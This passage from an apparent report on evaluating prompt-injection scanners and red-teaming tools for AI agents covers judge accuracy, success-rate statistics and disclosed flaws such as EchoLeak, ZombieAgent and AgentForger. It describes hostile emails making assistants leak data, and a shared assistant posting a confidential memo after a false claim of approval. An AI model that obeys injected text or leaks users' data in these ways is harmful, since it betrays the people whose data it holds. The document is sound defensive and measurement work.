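*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test bed for this kind of attack, measures agents rather than red-teaming tools. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, the chat service Slack, and an office suite with email, a calendar and files. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. After each test, ordinary code inspects the simulated application to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

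A typical AgentDojo experiment runs the same attack against different agents, so the score measures the agent, whereas GreyZone runs different red-teaming tools against the same application. AgentDojo also puts the hostile text directly into data that the agent's tools return, at points where an outsider could plausibly have written it. This guarantees delivery and makes comparisons between agents cleaner, but it can't show whether a red-teaming tool would have got the text there by itself.

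In 2024 the more capable models were often easier to attack. Weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked, just as they failed at many of the user's tasks. Such failures could have lowered the tools' scores against GreyZone's small models.

AgentDojo is becoming dated. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, reduced attack success on it to zero with a fairly simple filter that cleans a tool's output before the agent reads it. They concluded that such benchmarks need stronger attacks, and also found bugs and flawed measures of success. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, call AgentDojo static and offer a larger replacement, with more than 50 simulated services that testers can reset to any state they choose. In DTap, attacks succeeded about 25 per cent of the time against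 the most robust agent and about 60 per cent against the weakest.

Zhou and colleagues object that even a faithful copy of a service like Gmail lacks the permission checks and workflow of an application built on it. That is a fair reason to test the application itself before release. But for comparing 13 models, a simulated office is much quicker to set up and gives every model the same conditions.

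### A resistant target or a weak tool

When a test finds no breach, the target may have resisted or the tool may have been too weak, and the result alone doesn't show which. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, shows that this matters in practice. CAISI ran AgentDojo on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model. On tasks they had set aside for testing, the best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time against the same agent.

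More attempts have a similar effect. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across five attacker goals rose from 57 to 80 per cent. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes over 400 people making more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

Test results also depend on the model that writes the attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that stronger attacker models produced more effective injections, but that models with strict safety training sometimes refused to write any. If the attacker model keeps refusing, the tool will report no weaknesses even if the application has them. Zhou and colleagues used GPT models as attackers in their main evaluation partly to avoid such refusals.

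In one of GreyZone's Clawith scenarios, a group member can't contact a private agent that holds a confidential memo, but the group's shared assistant can. Promptfoo failed in all three runs of the main evaluation. In what appears to be a separate run, described as a case study, Promptfoo played the group member and said that someone senior had approved the request. The shared assistant accepted this without checking, fetched the memo and posted its contents to the group. A company that stopped testing after those three runs would have missed a weakness that the same tool could find.

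A target can also score well without resisting attacks. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that a weaker agent may have a low measured risk only because it can't complete the attacker's task. A model that hesitates can also look secure. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo under its default instructions. The researchers saw in the logs that it often put off financial actions when details were missing, so they told it to act without asking for clarification. The same model ran GreyZone's trading application, where five of six scenarios had no breaches, and hesitation may explain some of those results.

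Testers can narrow down the explanation by checking whether the attacker's goal is achievable at all. AgentDojo does this by giving the agent the goal as an ordinary user's request. For the office assistant, an employee would directly ask it to send the dummy contract to an outside address. If the assistant fails because the attachment tool is broken, its perfect score against injection doesn't show that it resists injection. If ordinary code blocks the message because the recipient isn't approved, the score reflects a working protection, and the company knows which control to keep.

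The developers can also check the tool by running the same attacks on a test copy of the application without its safeguards, as they would remove the secrecy rule when testing for the planted code. If the tool can't breach even that copy, its failure to breach the real application is weak evidence that the application is secure.

Zhou and colleagues take a negative result to mean only that the tool did not demonstrate the specified attack under the tested conditions. The report should state those conditions. *SoK* asks for the agent's version, its list of tools, a fingerprint of its instructions and policy, and the random seeds, so that others can repeat the test. For the shop, an accurate report would say that four tools, each given three attempts with one review per attempt, failed to make an assistant running on Claude Haiku 4.5 email a customer's data to a seller.

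## Judging success and reading the success rate

GreyZone's oracles could check purchases and outgoing mail because Zhou and colleagues had access to each application's records. Most scans have only the target's replies, so a judge has to decide from the text whether an attack worked. The attack success rate is the average of the judge's verdicts. If the judge gives each successful attempt a 1 and each failed attempt a 0, then for N attempts:

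attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) ÷ N

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the success rate depends on the judge as well as the target, since different judges can produce different rates from the same replies.

### Pattern matching and model judges

A pattern-matching judge searches the reply for fixed text. Song (2026) writes in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT began this way, looking for a password to detect a leak or the word "Sorry" to detect a refusal. These judges are fast, cheap to run and always give the same verdict on the same reply, but they ignore context. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Giskard judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the target had used it while agreeing to produce unethical content. One of garak's judges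 missed a successful jailbreak because the reply lacked a colon.

Some pattern-matching judges look for refusals and count every other response as a successful attack. Garak includes one whose phrases come from ChatGPT's refusals in an old collection of conversations, so a newer model that declines in different words may count as breached. The rule works even less well for indirect injection. If the office assistant ignores a hostile email and summarises the morning's mail, it has behaved correctly, but this judge would record a successful attack because the response contains no refusal.

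A model judge is a language model that reads the reply, usually along with the attack prompt, and applies a rubric, a written description of what counts as success. It can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar wording, but it also makes mistakes. Song reports that PyRIT's model judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies and harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers. Brokman and colleagues describe a reply that contained both a refusal and the forbidden answer. PyRIT's judge detected the answer but scored the attack as a failure because it treated any refusal as one. In a Giskard test, a model had added a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems. The judge then marked down a target that had correctly refused to help with hacking.

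The question put to a model judge affects which mistakes it makes. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares ten judge configurations for PyRIT with human labels. These two both use GPT-4o:

| What the judge decides | Accuracy | Flags that are correct | Real successes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the target refused, with anything else counting as a success | 83.3% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Whether the reply meets a stated description of success | 81.3% | 88.7% | 70.2% |

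The two judges are almost equally accurate, but one raises more false alarms, while the other, stricter judge misses nearly a third of the successes. Another configuration of the stricter judge, with the same model and temperature (the setting for randomness), found only 55 per cent of the successes, presumably because its prompt was different.

### A worked example

Suppose a scan of the office assistant collects 1,000 replies, 50 of which leak protected information. The judge flags 40 of the leaks but also flags 60 harmless replies.

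| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leak | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No leak | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The scan reports a success rate of 10 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent, and only 40 per cent of the flagged replies are real leaks. The judge still classifies 930 of the 1,000 replies correctly, but this 93 per cent accuracy is lower than the 95 per cent that a judge would score by never flagging anything.

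Collecting more replies wouldn't fix this. Next to the success rate, garak prints a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the sample. For 100 flags in 1,000 replies, the interval would run from about 8 to 12 per cent, which doesn't include the true rate. According to garak's *Reporting*, the interval allows for the judge's mistakes only when measurements of the judge's performance are available, and otherwise "a perfect detector is assumed". Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* shows a January 2026 evaluation of 38 detectors and notes that others have no score. Language models produced some of the labels used to calculate those scores.

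False alarms also make progress harder to see. If the developers fixed every leak and ran the scan again, a judge with the same false-alarm rate would still flag about 63 of 1,000 harmless replies. The reported success rate would fall only from 10 per cent to 6.3, and a manager might conclude that most of the problem remained.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation between the true rate and the rate that a scan will report on average:

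reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge catches, here 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes, here 60 out of 950, or 6.3 per cent. The leaks it catches add 4 percentage points to the reported rate, and the false alarms add 6.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same relation in reverse to correct a reported rate:

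true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives 5 per cent. To use it, someone has to label a sample of replies by hand, including some that the judge didn't flag. This is slow when leaks are rare, because a random 90 of the 900 unflagged replies would contain only about one missed leak.

The correction is also sensitive to small mistakes. If the testers overestimate the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, the corrected rate is 3.7 per cent instead of 5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is unstable when the judge is barely better than guessing, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Testers who reuse one set of measured errors for several targets also assume that the judge makes the same mistakes on each.

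A reported success rate of zero can be uninformative if the judge misses many failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in agents that carry out transactions. A zero from such a judge might mean that the agent never failed or that it failed only in ways the judge misses, and some human labels are needed to tell which.

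### Fujitsu's comparison of four scanners

In 2024 Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu published what they believed was the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners for language models. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval on four models with about 5,000 prompts, then labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' verdicts on whether each attack had succeeded. In the worst case, 37 per cent of a scanner's verdicts were wrong. PyRIT and Giskard, which relied more on language models as judges, were the most reliable overall.

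The worst case was in a group of garak tests that look for biased or offensive continuations of a text. Garak reported a success rate of 23 per cent on Cohere's Command-R model, with an estimated margin of error of 26 per cent. CyberSecEval's judge of generated code had margins of 18 to 20 per cent on reported rates of 10 to 20 per cent. With margins that large, the reported rates could hardly be used to rank the models.

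The margins are rough because the results cover 40 combinations of model and attack category, so each combination had only about 25 labels if the labels were evenly spread. The tools have also changed a great deal since the comparison, when Garak was at version 0.9 and PyRIT at 0.2. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest and shouldn't determine which tool a company uses.

### The 2026 follow-up on garak

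Erez and colleagues, also at Fujitsu, studied only garak. They ran 25 attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini and collected about 23,000 prompt–reply pairs. That total includes three runs of every scan, at a setting that makes a model's replies nearly repeatable, so there were far fewer distinct cases.

Garak's default judges, most of which match patterns, and Grok-4.1 with a general rubric assessed the same replies. They disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The largest disagreement, 97 per cent, was in a category that tests whether a model goes along with misleading claims. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce such consistent disagreement, so the judges were probably applying nearly opposite definitions of success.

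Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, so Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts, and treated its answers as correct. Garak's own judges matched those answers 72 per cent of the time on average, and Grok matched them 89 per cent of the time. The paper describes this as raising accuracy from 72 to 89 per cent. The improvement comes from replacing garak's judges with Grok, since GPT-5.2 was used only to measure accuracy.

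Three of the 22 categories account for about 60 per cent of the average improvement: misleading claims, malware, and attempts to derail a model until it repeats its training data. Replacing only the few worst judges is therefore good value. It brought accuracy to about 82 per cent and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan, which was about $15, while replacing all of them added $5.25. Accuracy was highest, at 89.9 per cent, when five categories kept garak's own judges.

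Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculated this range by taking the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, then adding it to Grok's success rate and subtracting it. They didn't observe a rate move that far. If two judges disagree on 33 of 100 replies, their rates differ by 33 points only if every disagreement goes the same way. If the disagreements are evenly split, the two rates are almost identical, even though the judges flag different replies.

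### Can a model check other models?

The 89 per cent figure is only as reliable as GPT-5.2's verdicts. The paper's first author checked those verdicts by labelling 200 replies, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 per cent of them. This is encouraging, but the check relied on one person and covered only about eight replies per category. Of GPT-5.2's 14 mistakes, 10 were false alarms, and seven of those came from security tests that used encoded instructions or control codes that can interfere with a terminal. GPT-5.2 may therefore be a less reliable reference for some security tests than the 93 per cent agreement suggests.

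High agreement can also be partly due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-5.2 had a kappa of 0.85. The judge in the worked example was also right 93 per cent of the time, but its kappa is only 0.5, because two judges who nearly always answer "no leak" will usually agree by chance. An accuracy figure from a sample with many successful attacks can't be applied directly to a scan in which successes are rare.

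A more serious worry is that models share blind spots. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four widely used safety judges against human labels for 6,642 replies, all of which another judge had flagged as harmful. The human labellers considered only 1,437 of them (22 per cent) harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, the four judges did little better than chance. These cases were unusually hard because the initial filter had removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the error rate doesn't carry over to an ordinary scan. But a second model judge may be a poor way to check the first one's flags.

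Agreement among the judges didn't help much either. For some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and still wrong. Three of the judges, each right slightly more than half the time overall, were right on only 17 to 30 per cent of the replies that all the others had misjudged. Similarly, when Erez and colleagues took a majority vote of three model judges, it matched GPT-5.2 88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone.

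Studies of prompt injection report better agreement with people, though the samples are small:

- *On Task, Off Track* (2026) had three experts label each case and found that its judge agreed with the majority 93 per cent of the time on harmful injections whose goals stayed close to the user's own task.
- *ACIArena* (2026) found 98 per cent agreement on 50 cases. One mistake in 50 is still compatible with an error rate of about 10 per cent.
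- *ASPI* (2026) compared two model judges with each other and with three human raters. In one condition the models agreed perfectly, but the paper itself points out that almost no attacks had succeeded there, which left little to disagree about.

A model is therefore a reasonable reference for finding badly wrong judges, such as garak's judge of misleading claims. It isn't good enough to settle a difference of a few percentage points unless people have checked it on the same target and kind of attack.

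### What research papers count as success

Judges can also disagree because nobody has defined success for them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge.

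Wan and colleagues then gave eight judges from this literature the same 1,040 replies, which two of Meta's older Llama models had produced in response to one automated jailbreak. The first author also labelled them all. By her labels, the attack succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent on Llama 3. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent.

All eight judges agreed that 918 of the replies were failures and 10 were successes. They disagreed on the other 112, including 39 of the 48 replies that the human annotator had labelled as successes.

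Two of the judges pointed to opposite conclusions about which model was safer:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's filter, which reads the reply without the request, also missed many of these because it has no category for misinformation. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. The difference between the models was not statistically significant when people judged the replies. The difference based on HarmBench's judgments was not significant either, once Wan and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons.

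The scoring threshold can affect the success rate as much as the choice of judge. One model judge rated replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3 per cent when only 5s did.

Large differences in success rate remained when the judge changed. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that alters a model's internals to disable its refusals, and all eight judges rated it far more successful than the jailbreak, though their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Because the labels come from one annotator, Wan and colleagues treat them as a point of reference, not as the truth.

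### Leaks and unauthorised actions

Most of this evidence comes from content tests. Wan and colleagues' study and *A Coin Flip for Safety* deal entirely with harmful text, as do most of the replies Microsoft used to test PyRIT's judges. The 37 per cent error in Fujitsu's first study also comes from a content test. The formulas apply to judges in any kind of test, but the error rates don't necessarily carry over to security tests.

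Erez and colleagues provide the best direct comparison because garak tests for both. The table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-5.2 in some of the categories.

| Garak category | Kind of failure | Garak's judges | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating known passages of text | Security, if the text is protected | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Instructions hidden in a document | Security | 89.3% | 91.3% |
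| Instructions typed by the user | Security | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| Encoded instructions | Security | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Output that could attack a browser | Security | 63.6% | 72.7% |
| Derailing a model until it repeats training data | Security, if the text is protected | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Malware requests | Content | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Misleading claims | Content | 2.0% | 93.7% |

Pattern matching does relatively well on several of the security tests. It beat Grok in four of the 22 categories, and three of those look for specific text: known passages, terminal control codes, and harmless strings that set off antivirus software. This makes sense, because a program that has been given the text only has to search for it. GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 did worse than Grok at judging repeated passages, scoring 61 and 57 per cent.

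An exact search is probably better than a model judge for finding the office assistant's planted reference code, as long as the search allows for spaces and hyphens. Exact searches are less useful when the assistant paraphrases a confidential contract. A model judge could recognise the paraphrase, but only if it has the contract for comparison and has information about who is allowed to see it.

As with the stolen contract, the reply alone may not reveal an unauthorised action. But garak's test of whether an attacker can misuse an agent's tools relies on a model judge that reads the agent's output. *LivePI* (2026) gives its model judge much more information, including the tool calls, their results and evidence from the test environment. The judge assesses separately whether the attack influenced the agent and whether it achieved its goal. That distinction would have helped in the banking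 test where the assistant picked the attacker as the payee but stopped to ask for confirmation. Where testers can inspect the application, they can use an oracle instead of guessing from text.

Unclear definitions are a problem in security tests too. Even with a written security policy, testers have to decide whether an attempted transfer or a leak of half a document counts as a successful attack. Readers can learn little from the success rate unless they know what the testers decided.

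### When two rates can be compared

People usually want a success rate to compare it with another one, to see whether a repair worked or which product is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues argued in January 2026 that many such comparisons aren't justified. The two rates have to estimate comparable quantities, and each has to be a valid measurement of its quantity. In practice, the tests should have the same goals, conditions and rule for counting successes, and a judge whose errors don't favour one side.

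Suppliers can't usefully compare success rates if their tests had different goals. An assistant may reveal its system instructions 30 per cent of the time and a confidential contract 1 per cent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem in a large study of jailbreaks, which reported that attacks were especially successful at making GPT models break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They read the ten test requests in that category and considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two perfectly acceptable, so a model that helped with those two hadn't failed.

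Test conditions include what the attacker can reach, how much the attacker knows and how the target is set up. A test through the chat window alone can't be compared with one that also plants email, and a change to the system instructions may alter the result. Garak also grades each target relative to a set of other models. A target's relative grade can fall when that set changes, even if the target stays the same, and Garak's documentation notes that frequent changes to the set make runs harder to compare.

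Using the same judge on two systems can produce different success rates even when the true rates are equal and the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each system succeed half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. On system A, it correctly flags 76 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the failures. On system B, it correctly flags 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the failures. The reported success rates are therefore 46 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B, which makes B look considerably less safe than A.

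This can happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method. Their examples are all jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same for leaks. A judge might raise more false alarms on an assistant that often quotes long passages from ordinary emails.

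### One try or fifty

How a study counts successes can change its success rate more than anything else. Some studies report the share of single attempts that succeed. Others give the attacker several attempts at each goal and count the goal as achieved if any attempt works.

Suppose an attack has a 2 per cent chance of making the office assistant send the contract. If 50 attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 64 per cent. Both figures are correct, but 2 per cent is useful for estimating how often an attack will work, and 64 per cent for estimating what a persistent attacker can achieve.

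Garak now reports both the ordinary success rate and "hit@k", the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k tries. If each of five prompts succeeds once in five tries, the ordinary success rate is 20 per cent and hit@5 is 100 per cent.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that used different rules to count success for two jailbreak methods, giving one a rate of 89 per cent and the other 31 per cent. The higher rate was based on the best of 392 replies for each goal, and the lower rate on a single reply. With 392 independent tries, even a 1 per cent chance per try gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one success, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. OpenAI reported success rates of 84 per cent for GPT-Red and 13 per cent for human testers but didn't publish the number of attempts, so its comparison may have the same problem.

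Repetition alone can be a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with randomness set high and no jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 per cent on the same model with roughly 50 tries. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of that jailbreak's apparent success came from trying repeatedly.

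Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In the worked example, the judge wrongly flags 6.3 per cent of harmless replies. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 50 harmless replies 96 per cent of the time, and the report would list an assistant that never leaks anything as almost certain to leak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in a jailbreak method that can make up to 10,000 tries per request. On one model, the method had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after the researchers allowed for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. For the office assistant, a person could read the flagged replies until they found a real leak.

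Testers cannot work out the share of goals that will succeed at least once in 50 tries from the average single-try rate alone. If every goal has a 2 per cent chance of success on each try, about 64 per cent of goals will succeed within 50 tries. If instead 2 per cent of goals always succeed and the rest never do, the average single-try rate is still 2 per cent, but only 2 per cent of goals will succeed within 50 tries. Testers need to keep the result of every try, grouped by goal, to know which case they have.

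### No failures in 300 tries

A system with a clean scan may still fail more often than people tend to assume. If the office assistant leaked the contract in 1 per cent of attempts, the chance of no leaks in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 0 leaks in 300 attempts is therefore consistent with a true rate as high as nearly 1 per cent.

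If no leaks are found, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. Bringing that limit down to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts. The approximation assumes that the judge catches every leak. If it catches only 80 per cent, the limit after 300 attempts rises from 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent. Even a small remaining rate could matter for an assistant that handles thousands of emails from strangers every week.

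The attempts also have to be independent, and in a scan they often aren't. Three hundred attempts might be ten prompts sent 30 times each. If the assistant reliably resists those ten, repeating them gives little information about whether it would resist an eleventh.

This calculation and the one for 50 tries both assume that the chance of success stays the same from one try to the next. An attacker who adapts to each response may do better with every attempt, so 64 per cent could be far too low. The limit of 1 per cent applies only to attacks like those in the scan. Running the old attacks more times would not have predicted how well CAISI's new ones worked on the same agent.

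## What human testers find in deployed products

Human red teamers wrote the new attacks that worked much better than the old ones against CAISI's agent, but CAISI had already chosen the agent, the tasks and the attacker's goals. People who test a deployed product have to decide for themselves what is worth protecting and where an attacker might get in, and much of what they find depends on those decisions.

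### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

In January 2025, Microsoft's red team published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which presents eight lessons from its work. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. (Microsoft's paper on PyRIT reports more than 100 operations, so Microsoft presumably counted them differently in the two papers.) The team looks for weaknesses and leaves the repairs to the people who build each product.

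The team starts with the damage an attacker could do and works backwards to the ways of causing it. For the office assistant, the team starts with the contract and the salary file instead of a collection of jailbreaks. The same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patients' records in another, and the second product deserves more attention. Considering what the system can do also rules out some tests, such as sending encoded instructions to a small model that can't decode them.

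Microsoft's testers found that simple, hand-written attacks often worked as well as ones computed from a model's internal parameters, and sometimes better. Most commercial products don't give outsiders access to those parameters. The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers obtained private user data by combining hand-written prompt injections with the product's ability to run code. A tool that tested each part separately could have rated each weakness as minor.

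The paper's only full case study of a security failure concerns a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling video. An attacker might have been able to reach internal resources and gain extra privileges by uploading a malicious file, without using a prompt. Retraining the model would not have fixed the flaw, because it was in FFmpeg. The application's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

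Two of the lessons concern automation. Automated tools let the team try many more attacks than it could by hand, and estimate how often an attack works by repeating it. But people still set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. The team also found that models used as judges were reliable on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity.

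This is the opinion of experienced testers and should carry some weight, but Microsoft didn't measure what people and tools each contributed. The other four case studies are all about content, including a chatbot's replies to a distressed user and gender bias in generated images. Microsoft also contrasts harmful content with traditional security weaknesses, which it describes as usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. That description fits the FFmpeg flaw much better than it fits a prompt injection that leaks a contract one time in twenty.

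Tools have since taken on more of the human testers' work. Dreadnode's agent now chooses attacks and grades its own findings, and GPT-Red outscored human testers in OpenAI's comparison, though people still set the objectives in both cases. Microsoft advised favouring simple attacks partly because real attackers rarely use expensive methods when cheap ones work. PyRIT's runs in the GreyZone benchmark showed that adaptive attacks have since become cheap too.

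The last of the eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Microsoft expects developers to bring prompt injections largely under control, as they did with buffer overflows, a kind of memory bug that was common in the early 2000s. Progress has been uneven so far. Fortune (2025) reports that after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, several outside researchers showed that they could manipulate it with a few hidden words.

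### Four weaknesses that outsiders found

#### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which resembles the office assistant, can draw on a company's email, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a weakness, known as EchoLeak, that could have let an outsider extract information from Copilot. The attack arrived by email and required no clicks. Microsoft credited Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, and a Microsoft employee.

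Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, lists the weakness as fully mitigated, not exploited, and requiring no action from customers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also reported no evidence of malicious use.

Copilot has had similar problems since. In May, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory with the same title as the one for EchoLeak. In June it published another with that title, for a command-injection flaw that could again let an outsider obtain information.

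#### ZombieAgent

The ZombieAgent attack affected ChatGPT users who had connected the chatbot to services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive or GitHub. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, reported it to OpenAI in September 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Babo showed that a hostile email could make ChatGPT leak a user's data, and that the attack could persist and expose the user's later conversations.

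OpenAI had recently fixed a related weakness, ShadowLeak, which Radware reported on 18 June 2025. OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that the fix was in place. It restricted how ChatGPT handled web addresses, but Babo found a way to leak data without breaking that restriction. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates the second fix to 16 December but doesn't explain how it works.

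OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a safeguard against this general kind of leak. An agent can open an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains it, because such an address is unlikely to hold a user's private data. Otherwise, the agent tries a different site or the user sees a warning. The post doesn't mention ZombieAgent, so this may or may not be the December fix. OpenAI cautions that the safeguard won't make the pages themselves trustworthy.

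The announcement doesn't establish whether anyone misused ZombieAgent. Radware (2026) quotes one of its executives saying that companies can't see what their agents are doing and that attackers are "already exploiting" this blind spot. But Radware names no victims, and its legal notice lists the executive's statement as an example of a forward-looking statement.

#### AgentForger

On 23 July 2026, Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, disclosed AgentForger, a weakness in the part of ChatGPT that employees use to build agents for their workplace. If an employee clicked a malicious link, an attacker could create an agent with that employee's access to email, calendar, files and chat, and switch off its approval requests. The attack worked only if the employee was logged in and had already connected at least one of those services.

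Zenity reported the weakness on 4 June. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged it within a day and fixed it within four days by removing the link setting that had made the attack possible. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no evidence that anyone had abused the weakness.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* classifies AgentForger as cross-site request forgery, a well-known web flaw in which a link or page makes a logged-in person's browser do something the person didn't intend. Usually the browser performs a single action, such as changing a setting. With AgentForger, that action created an agent that could keep working for the attacker, so a tester who rated it like an ordinary case would have badly underestimated its severity.

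#### Claude for Chrome

Also in July, Manifold Security publicly disclosed a weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension the user had installed could trigger some of the assistant's built-in tasks and have it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. By default, the user had to approve the task first. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold rated the weakness's severity as high by default and critical for users who had turned approvals off.

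Unlike the other three, this weakness was still in dispute when its finders published it. Anthropic had restricted other extensions to a fixed set of tasks in May, and according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, it closed the researchers' reports as resolved. The researchers objected that any extension could still request those tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold still found the gap in the July version, eight releases later.

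Even after a complete fix, the assistant could still read the user's mail, because its job requires it. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes bugs that vendors fix from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch changes. A scanner can report a bug, but someone at the company has to decide whether the assistant should have that much access.

### Whether a scan could have found them

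Microsoft's EchoLeak advisory and the announcements from Radware and Zenity don't mention scans, so it is unclear whether anyone had scanned these products beforehand. The table gives a judgement based on the kind of weakness in each case and includes Microsoft's FFmpeg example for comparison.

| Weakness | Prepared prompts typed into the chat | A tool that plants hostile content | Conventional security testing |
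|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No | Possibly | Unlikely |
| ZombieAgent | No | Possibly, if it adapted its attacks | Unlikely |
| AgentForger | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Claude for Chrome | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Outdated FFmpeg | No | Unlikely | Probably |

EchoLeak and ZombieAgent both arrived by email, so a scan through the chat window would have missed that entry point. A tool that can plant an email, such as PyRIT, might have found them, but it would also have needed an oracle to monitor the route by which the data left.

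ZombieAgent would have been harder to find because OpenAI had already blocked the route ShadowLeak used. Replaying ShadowLeak after that first fix would presumably have found no weakness. Babo had to examine the fix and look for what it still allowed. An attacker model that adapts to a defence might have done the same, given enough attempts and a clear goal.

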